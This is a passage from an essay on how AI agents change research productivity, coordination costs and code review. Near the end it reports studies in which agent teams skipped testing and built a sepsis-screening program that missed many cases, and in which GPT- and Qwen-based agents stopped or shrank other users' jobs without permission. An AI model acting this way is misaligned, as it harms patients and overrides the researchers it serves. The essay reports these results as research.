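Social scientists who study past events face a similar limit. They often rely on natural experiments, in which a change such as a new law affects some places but not similar ones. *The 100x Research Institution*, an essay about automating research in political science, points out that computing power cannot create more natural experiments. Its author used AI to extend an earlier study of voting by mail and expects to repeat the update automatically after every election, but each new result will still have to wait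 for an election.

### When it is unclear what counts as finished

A program can often check a calculation but not whether the result answers the question. In *AI Agents as a Research Team*, agents built a model that predicts a star's spectrum, the brightness of its light at each wavelength, from properties such as temperature and chemical composition. They noticed that the data for one evaluation had been prepared differently from the training data, and correcting this made the average error much smaller. They also found that as magnesium increased, the predicted absorption of light first strengthened and then weakened. The average error could not show whether this reversal was a mistake, and nobody ran the further reference calculations needed to find out.

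The two astronomers estimate that the analysis, figures and first draft took less than a week. Their estimate excludes building the database of 216,651 spectra, writing the earlier code and revising the paper after peer review.

Scott Wallsten, an economist at the Technology Policy Institute, used AI to produce *Already Being Built* (2026), a hundred-page study of how much new broadband service six subsidy programs caused and how much would have arrived anyway. In *What I Learned Running a Hundred-Page Empirical Study With AI* (2026), Wallsten writes that such a project would once have taken a year with a research assistant. It took about two weeks without one, a speedup of around 26x in elapsed time.

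Claude assembled the data, wrote the code, ran the analysis and drafted text. Wallsten chose the questions, methods and comparison groups, reviewed the results at each step and read some of the code, but does not report how many hours he spent. Suppose he spent 100 hours, and the older approach would have taken 300 of his hours and 1,500 of a research assistant's. The speedup would be 18x in total researcher hours but only 3x in Wallsten's own. The first figure matters more to an institute that pays both salaries, and the second to an economist deciding how many studies to take on.

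A second AI agent, OpenAI's Codex, wrote its own code to re-estimate the results. It matched 561 of the 563 numbers in the tables, and the other two were rounding errors. This kind of check takes little effort and is useful for verifying the calculations. Codex started from the data Claude had assembled for the project, although it also checked much of that assembly.

The study compares places that received subsidies with similar places that did not. If companies were already more likely to build in the subsidised places, the estimated effect would be too large even if Codex reproduced every number. Someone who knows the broadband industry has to judge whether the two groups were comparable, and other experts may disagree.

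*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports a test by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from work where its own staff could judge success, and graded the results by hand. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Benchmarks mostly use tasks with clear answers, which may be why they did not predict this gap.

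On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so having them grade themselves would not have solved these problems.

These results do not rule out large savings, because employees might be able to repair the drafts quickly. Epoch's grades do not measure repair time. Savings also depend on the required standard. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre, so a client who would have accepted the contractor's work could have accepted theirs.

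### The researcher's expertise

Experts can check an agent's work faster than newcomers, but they also need less time to do the task themselves. In the invented example below, an expert and a newcomer use the same agent for the same task and reach the same quality.

| | Expert | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Hours without AI | 20 | 60 |
| Hours with the agent, including checking and repair | 8 | 30 |
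| Speedup | 2.5x | 2x |
| Hours saved | 12 | 30 |

The expert has the higher speedup, but the newcomer saves more hours. With slightly different numbers, the newcomer could have the higher speedup too. A newcomer who doesn't know what to check might also distort the comparison by stopping after six hours and reporting a 10x speedup.

*Can LLMs Produce Original Astronomy Research in a Semester?* (Zabludoff, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) describes how newcomers fared with AI models in a graduate class at the University of Arizona. In autumn 2025, seven first-year students used the models to research unsolved questions about galaxies. Five of them specialised in other areas of astronomy. All seven completed a draft paper with new results, but none of the drafts was ready to submit. About half of the students thought the models had saved them time.

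Most of the students used the models for 5 to 10 hours in total, including time spent finding out what the models could do. Zabludoff and colleagues do not report the total hours spent on each project, and no students did the same assignment without AI. The answers about time saved are therefore opinions, with no measured baseline to check them against.

One student had known very little about modern galaxy research when forming their first ideas, and said the models saved time for that reason. But the class found that output is harder to check outside one's own field. About 20% of the time, the models returned false citations, links or summaries of papers. They sometimes invented uncertainties for published measurements, often 10% of the value. In one project, the models mixed parameters from two papers on the Milky Way's gravity. The student eventually traced impossible simulation results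 to this mistake, which a specialist might have recognised much sooner.

AI can lead even experts into work that their usual checks don't suit. The economist Joshua Gans normally tests a theoretical argument by moving back and forth between the mathematics and an intuitive explanation. In *Reflections on Vibe Researching*, he recalls that AI tempted him into more general mathematics, where this method failed to reveal that his papers claimed too much. One referee always noticed, but rarely more than one, which left little margin for error. If each of three referees independently has a one-in-three chance of spotting such a problem, all three will miss it about 30% of the time.

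Experts also have less to gain when they are already very fast, as the programmers in METR's first trial may have been. Wallsten is an expert too, but the comparison was with a project in which an assistant did much of the work. Experts may gain far more on tasks they would have delegated than on tasks they would have done quickly themselves.

### Separating the field from the person and the tool

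The cases differ in who used the AI, which tools they had and what they counted, as well as in field.

| Case | User | AI | Reported gain | Human hours counted with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic reviews | The team that built the system | gpt-oss-120b | 385 hours of work against 20 of runtime | None |
| Psychology | Researchers, some employed by the system's maker | Several commercial models | "Weeks to months" against 17 hours of runtime | None |
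| Stellar spectra | Two astronomers with earlier work on the problem | Grok agents | Less than a week, no comparison | None |
| Ticket search | An intern and two company researchers | Claude, Cursor and GPT-OSS agents | 10 months against 10 weeks | None |
| Galaxies | Seven first-year students | Mostly 2025 chatbots | About half thought they saved time | Only hours using the models |
| Broadband | A senior economist | Claude and Codex agents | A year against two weeks | None, only elapsed time |

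In the last two rows, the gain is larger in economics than in astronomy, but the economist was also more experienced, used newer agents and already knew the field. Any of these differences, rather than the discipline itself, could explain the larger gain. Wallsten also chose to write about this project after it had gone well, whereas the class included every student.

The study of systematic reviews separates the task from the tool better, because it tested five models on the same articles. The models' average scores ranged only from 0.67 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best score at each stage ranged from 0.63 for extracting disease parameters to 0.87 for screening full articles. The kind of task therefore made more difference than the choice among these models. Changing the model also made little difference to the best ticket search, in which a single agent reached 33.5% with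 the open model GPT-OSS, 33.8% with Claude and 34.3% with Cursor. However, the researchers did not vary one factor at a time and ran only a few series of experiments.

Both comparisons measure quality rather than researcher hours, and two models with equal scores could need very different amounts of supervision. The choice of model can also matter a great deal on other tasks, as the 17-point gap in Epoch's test shows.

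An experiment could separate the effect of the field from the effect of the researcher's expertise. Astronomers and economists would each do tasks from both fields, using the same agent for a random half of the tasks and doing the rest by hand. If both groups gained more on the economics tasks, the work itself would probably be the reason. If each group gained more in its own field, expertise would be the better explanation. The researchers would have to log every hour they spent on checking and repair, which no one did in any of the six cases.

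## Coordination costs when a team uses agents

An directed the agents alone, so none of the ten-day project's 80 hours went to meetings with co-authors or reading a colleague's code. Most research groups have several members, who spend part of their time dividing the work, sharing what they know, and reviewing and combining each other's results. This time is called the *coordination cost*. Agents can leave it unchanged, raise it by giving everyone more to read, or lower it by letting fewer people do the job. A speedup measured on one person does not show which will happen.

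### Why teams don't grow forever

In *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book of essays on managing software projects, Brooks argues that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task without communicating, as in picking cotton. In programming, each new member needs training, which adds the same amount of work each time. Communication can grow much faster. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, a team of *n* people has

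*n*(*n* − 1)/2

links. Two people have one link, five have ten, and ten have 45.

In Brooks's example, three people plan to finish a project in four months but reach the first monthly milestone a month late. The manager adds two people. An experienced member spends the third month training them, so none of those three does any planned work that month, and the team loses some finished work when it redivides the tasks. The project is as late as if nobody had joined.

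Agents can join a late project without a month of training, but someone still has to tell them whatever the files leave out. The number of coordination links also depends on how the team organises its agents. Five people with three agents each make 20 workers, who would have 190 links if every pair had to coordinate directly. If each agent deals only with its own user, there are 25 links, 10 between people and 15 between people and agents. The difference already matters, because Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users run at least three agents at once at some point each week.

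The economists Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, explain why teams form despite these costs. People who specialise become better at their part of the work, but a larger group of specialists is harder to coordinate. Net output per member is

*y* = *B*(*H*, *n*) − *C*(*n*),

where *B* is what each member produces thanks to specialisation, *H* is general knowledge and *C* is the coordination cost per member. A team should keep growing until one more specialist adds as much to *C* as to *B*. A historian who studied only a few years of history would know them extremely well, for example, but would constantly have to consult the specialists in the years before and after.

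Agents could make the best team size larger or smaller. The table below uses invented numbers, with *B* = 20√*n* and *C* = 5(*n* − 1) for a team without agents. In the third column, agents double what every specialist produces. In the last column, they also double what a person produces alone, but colleagues add less because the agents supply so much specialist knowledge (*B* = 40*n*^0.25).

| Team size | Net output per member without agents | Agents double specialists' output | Agents replace some specialist knowledge |
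|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 23 | 52 | 43 |
| 4 | 25 | 65 | 42 |
| 9 | 20 | 80 | 29 |
| 16 | 5 | 85 | 5 |

The best team size is four without agents. It rises to 16 if agents make specialists more productive and falls to two or three if agents replace some of what specialists know. If a team of nine adopted agents that replace some of this knowledge and kept all its members, it would produce 1.5 times as much per person as before, although a person working alone would produce twice as much.

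Becker and Murphy expected growing knowledge to make teams larger, because general knowledge usually makes specialist training more productive. They also noticed an opposite effect, in that research on law and economics needs less coordination when the economist is also a lawyer. An economist who gets reliable legal answers from an agent would have a similar advantage without a law degree.

### A team of five

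In this example, five researchers each work 40 hours a week, for a weekly total of 200 hours. Each finished analysis takes the hours shown below. Agents greatly reduce the time needed to make an analysis but increase the time needed to check it.

| Researcher hours per analysis | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Making | 30 | 6 |
| Checking | 5 | 8 |
| Coordination | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| **Total** | **43.75** | **22.75** |
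| **Analyses per week** | **4.6** | **8.8** |

A team member who times only the work of producing an analysis would report a 5x speedup. Producing and checking an analysis now takes 14 hours instead of 35, a 2.5x speedup. The team's output rises only 1.9x, because each analysis needs as much coordination as before. The five people now spend a total of 77 hours a week coordinating, up from 40.

The gain depends on how coordination time grows with the number of analyses. If the team still needs only 40 hours a week for coordination, perhaps because the weekly meeting takes the same time however much there is to discuss, it produces 11.4 analyses in the other 160 hours and the gain is the full 2.5x. If each analysis has to fit with all the others, coordination time per analysis may grow in proportion to the number of analyses. In that case the team produces 7.2 analyses a week, a gain of 1.6x,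 and spends half its time coordinating.

Agents may also let a smaller team do the work. The original five people spent 40 hours a week coordinating across ten links, or four hours per link. Two people have one link, so they have 76 of their 80 hours left for making and checking. At 14 hours per analysis, they produce 5.4 a week, more than the five people did without agents. Output per researcher hour rises 3.0x, more than the 2.5x that each person gains on making and checking. Even if the two spent 16 hours a week coordinating instead of four, they would match the old team's output.

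The other three researchers could then start their own projects. This works only if two people with agents know enough to do what five did, including noticing when an answer from outside their own specialty is wrong. A laboratory that needs someone to run an instrument all day cannot shrink its team this way.

### Hours that move to colleagues

Some of the extra coordination work falls to people who never used an agent. A doctoral student might write an analysis program in 10 hours with an agent instead of 30 by hand. The student's time log, which leaves out colleagues' hours, would show a speedup of 3x. Each colleague who wants to extend the program would need three hours to understand the handwritten version, because the student could explain every choice, but eight hours for the agent's version, because the student has not read all of it closely. With two such colleagues, the group's total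 falls from 36 hours to 26, a speedup of 1.4x. With four, the group saves nothing, and with five it loses five hours.

Software companies and open-source projects are good places to look for this, because programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which someone else reviews before it joins the shared code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey with 239 valid responses. 77.8% of respondents said more pull requests needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% described the increase as moderate or significant. Most also complained of low-effort requests from newcomers. These answers do not show how many more hours reviewers worked.

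*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that programmers at a large multinational company said AI had added to the burden of code review. They blamed quality problems, pressure to be productive, programmers who took too little care over their own changes, and more and larger review requests. Those who used AI to help with reviewing did not have less difficulty keeping up, but this is only a correlation, and the people with the most to review may have been the most likely to try AI. At a mid-sized company that told its staff to double their output with AI, the review load doubled too, and AI reviews largely replaced human ones.

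Using AI to review code can save one person's time while wasting another's. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) finds that agents make more suggestions than human reviewers, but programmers adopt the human suggestions significantly more often (56.5% of them), and someone still has to read the rejected ones. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examines open-source projects that began using GitHub's Copilot reviewer. The tool eased the load on the maintainers who run the projects. Contributors sent more pull requests for the first few months, but later sent fewer than contributors to the comparison projects, and more of the requests failed. Measuring only the maintainers' time would miss these later effects on contributors.

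The effect on waiting times is mixed. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that reviews involving several agents, or started by an agent, had shorter delays in projects that adopted AI gradually or moved quickly to agents. In projects that rushed to adopt language models, AI collaboration was associated with longer delays.

Academic papers also take up referees' time. Suppose a paper takes its author 300 hours and three referees five hours each. If agents cut the author's time to 100 hours, the total falls from 315 hours to 115, a speedup of 2.7x compared with 3x for the author alone. Refereeing therefore makes little difference if the papers are as good as before. But if the drafts get worse and referees accept one in five instead of one in two, the total hours per accepted paper fall only from 630 to 575, a speedup of 1.1x, and refereeing alone rises from 30 hours per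 accepted paper to 75. Authors could avoid much of this by checking their drafts more carefully, but they have little reason to if they get no credit for saving referees' time.

Colleagues may also have to fix an agent's errors. Suppose an agent saves one researcher 10 hours on a dataset, but in one case out of five leaves an additional error that takes a colleague 30 hours to trace and fix. The group then saves four hours on average. Even careful experiments can miss this extra time. METR's first trial, for example, did not count the reviewers' hours.

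### Experiments with people and AI in teams

Field experiments can show whether AI replaces a colleague or mainly helps people who already work together. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports a 2024 experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company. They spent a day developing ideas, such as new products or packaging, for real problems in their business units. Some worked alone, and others worked in pairs of one commercial employee and one from research and development. Half of the individuals and half of the pairs, chosen at random, had a tool based on GPT-4. Company executives had complained that the two departments struggled to find time to meet and that cultural differences lowered the quality of the ideas.

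Experts rated the solutions without knowing who had used AI. The table gives the average quality in standard deviations above that of people working alone without AI, and the share of solutions in the top tenth.

| Condition | Quality | Share in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people without AI | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% |

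One person with AI did at least as well on average as two people without it. When people had AI, adding a second person raised average quality by only 0.02 standard deviations while doubling the researcher hours. Pairs with AI also produced better work on average than pairs without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

If their chances were independent, two people each working alone with AI would be about as likely as the pair to produce at least one solution in the top tenth (1 − 0.923², or 14.8%, compared with 15.0%). This weakens the case for keeping the pair together, although someone would have to recognise the better solution, and AI did not help with that. Pairs without AI picked the best of their own five initial ideas about half the time, compared with about 37% for people using AI.

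AI largely removed the difference between the ideas of specialists who worked alone. Without it, commercial employees proposed more market-oriented ideas and research and development employees proposed more technical ones. In Becker and Murphy's model, this kind of change would make smaller teams more attractive. But AI also lengthened the solutions of people working alone from about 380 words to about 890, so reading one in full would take more than twice as long.

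In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an agent based on GPT-4o, and gave them 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as they could for a think tank's report. The agent could write text, choose and generate images, and send messages, but only people could submit the finished advertisements. People with an AI partner made 50% more advertisements each than people with a human partner, but a pair of people still made more in total. If a pair of people makes 100 advertisements, or 50 each, one person with the agent makes about 75.

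The experiment doesn't show how much of this 50% difference came from the agent, because no one worked alone. The agent accounts for all of it if a person alone would have made 50 advertisements. If a person alone would have made 75, the whole difference came from having to coordinate with another person. Coordination could have slowed pairs substantially, because both people had to approve each submission.

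People with an AI partner sent 56% more messages than people with a human partner, and edited the text directly 73% less. More of their messages contained instructions or plans, and fewer were social. Pairs of people tended to be more productive when a larger share of their messages was social, while people with an AI partner tended to be less productive.

Raters preferred the text of the advertisements made with AI but the images in those made by pairs of people. Ju and Aral then ran a sample of the advertisements on X, where they were shown about 4.9 million times, and the two kinds performed about equally well. The advertisements made with AI were also more alike. A research group could lose variety in the same way if ten members with agents all tried similar ideas. Each member might work faster while the group explored less, and adding up their individual speedups would not reveal that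 loss.

Participants in both experiments worked in 2024 with AI models that are now outdated. Neither experiment lasted long enough to include the slow parts of teamwork, such as understanding what a colleague did six months ago. Newer agents might shift the balance further towards individuals. They might also make the remaining colleagues more valuable, because more of the work would be choosing between results that look good.

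### Agents in teams

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in a team often did less checking than one agent working alone, although a researcher who delegates to several agents may expect them to check each other. The study compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both.

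With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the weakest two. Teams that caught fewer cases also spent less on treatment, so the gap partly reflects a different trade-off between catching cases and limiting spending. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a researcher can't predict from one task how a team of agents will behave on another.

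Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams tested the finished program as a whole less often, so they were less likely to notice that it would harm patients. When they noticed, they were less likely to try to fix it. Averaged over the models, single agents caught 24 points more cases than teams. The difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation fitted the news task less well.

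The researchers tried having agents review each other's work, telling the reviewers to look for safety problems, and giving the whole team a group chat, but none of these worked reliably. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished program and permission to change any file, helped more, raising the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points. Adding a safety document written by the project manager increased the gain to 32 points.

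These results matter for the time people spend checking, although the study did not measure it. Even if an agent reports that another agent has approved each part, the researcher still has to make sure that someone tested the whole. Suppose a single agent finishes an analysis in eight hours and a person checks it in two. If a team of agents finishes in two hours but the person needs four to check how the parts fit together, the elapsed time falls from ten hours to six while the researcher's time doubles. A safety lead might reduce the checking time, but only an experiment that timed the human checkers could show by how much.

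Colleagues' agents can also interfere with each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served a whole group with a team of agents, one for each user. In one of its four simulated settings, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for running jobs on a language model, and the budget was too small for everyone. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when the team's agents could message each other.

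| Setting | What counts as success | One shared agent | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research jobs | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Code changes before a deadline | Value of changes added in time, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic appointments | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, where agents arranged a group meal or trip, a shared agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often.

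On the research jobs, fewer agents acted as the group grew. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs without it, but a researcher whose experiment was cancelled would probably not consider that good coordination.

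Each setting needed a different remedy. A lead agent always improved the results on the research jobs. For the code changes, telling Opus 5 agents which changes mattered most was enough. At the clinic, clearer instructions to book urgent patients the same day raised Opus 5's success rate to 95%, higher than the shared agent's. A lead made almost no difference to the meals and trips, where agents often placed the order before reading a message about the request. When the order was blocked until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 succeeded on 73% of the runs it had previously failed, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without the block.

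Some of these remedies need human time, which Paliskara and colleagues did not measure. Somebody has to decide whose job matters most, and the researchers may disagree. If sixteen people settle the order in a 15-minute meeting, they use four researcher hours. That is worthwhile if it prevents the loss of a night of experiments, but daily meetings would be a substantial overhead. A shared agent might save them the meeting, though each researcher would have to trust it to treat their work fairly.

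Large teams of agents can still achieve a lot. Paliskara and colleagues note that many agents working together produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Those agents had a common goal, and a computer could check the finished proof. A research group whose members want different things from the same budget has neither advantage, so its members would have to spend more of their own time agreeing on priorities and checking the combined result.
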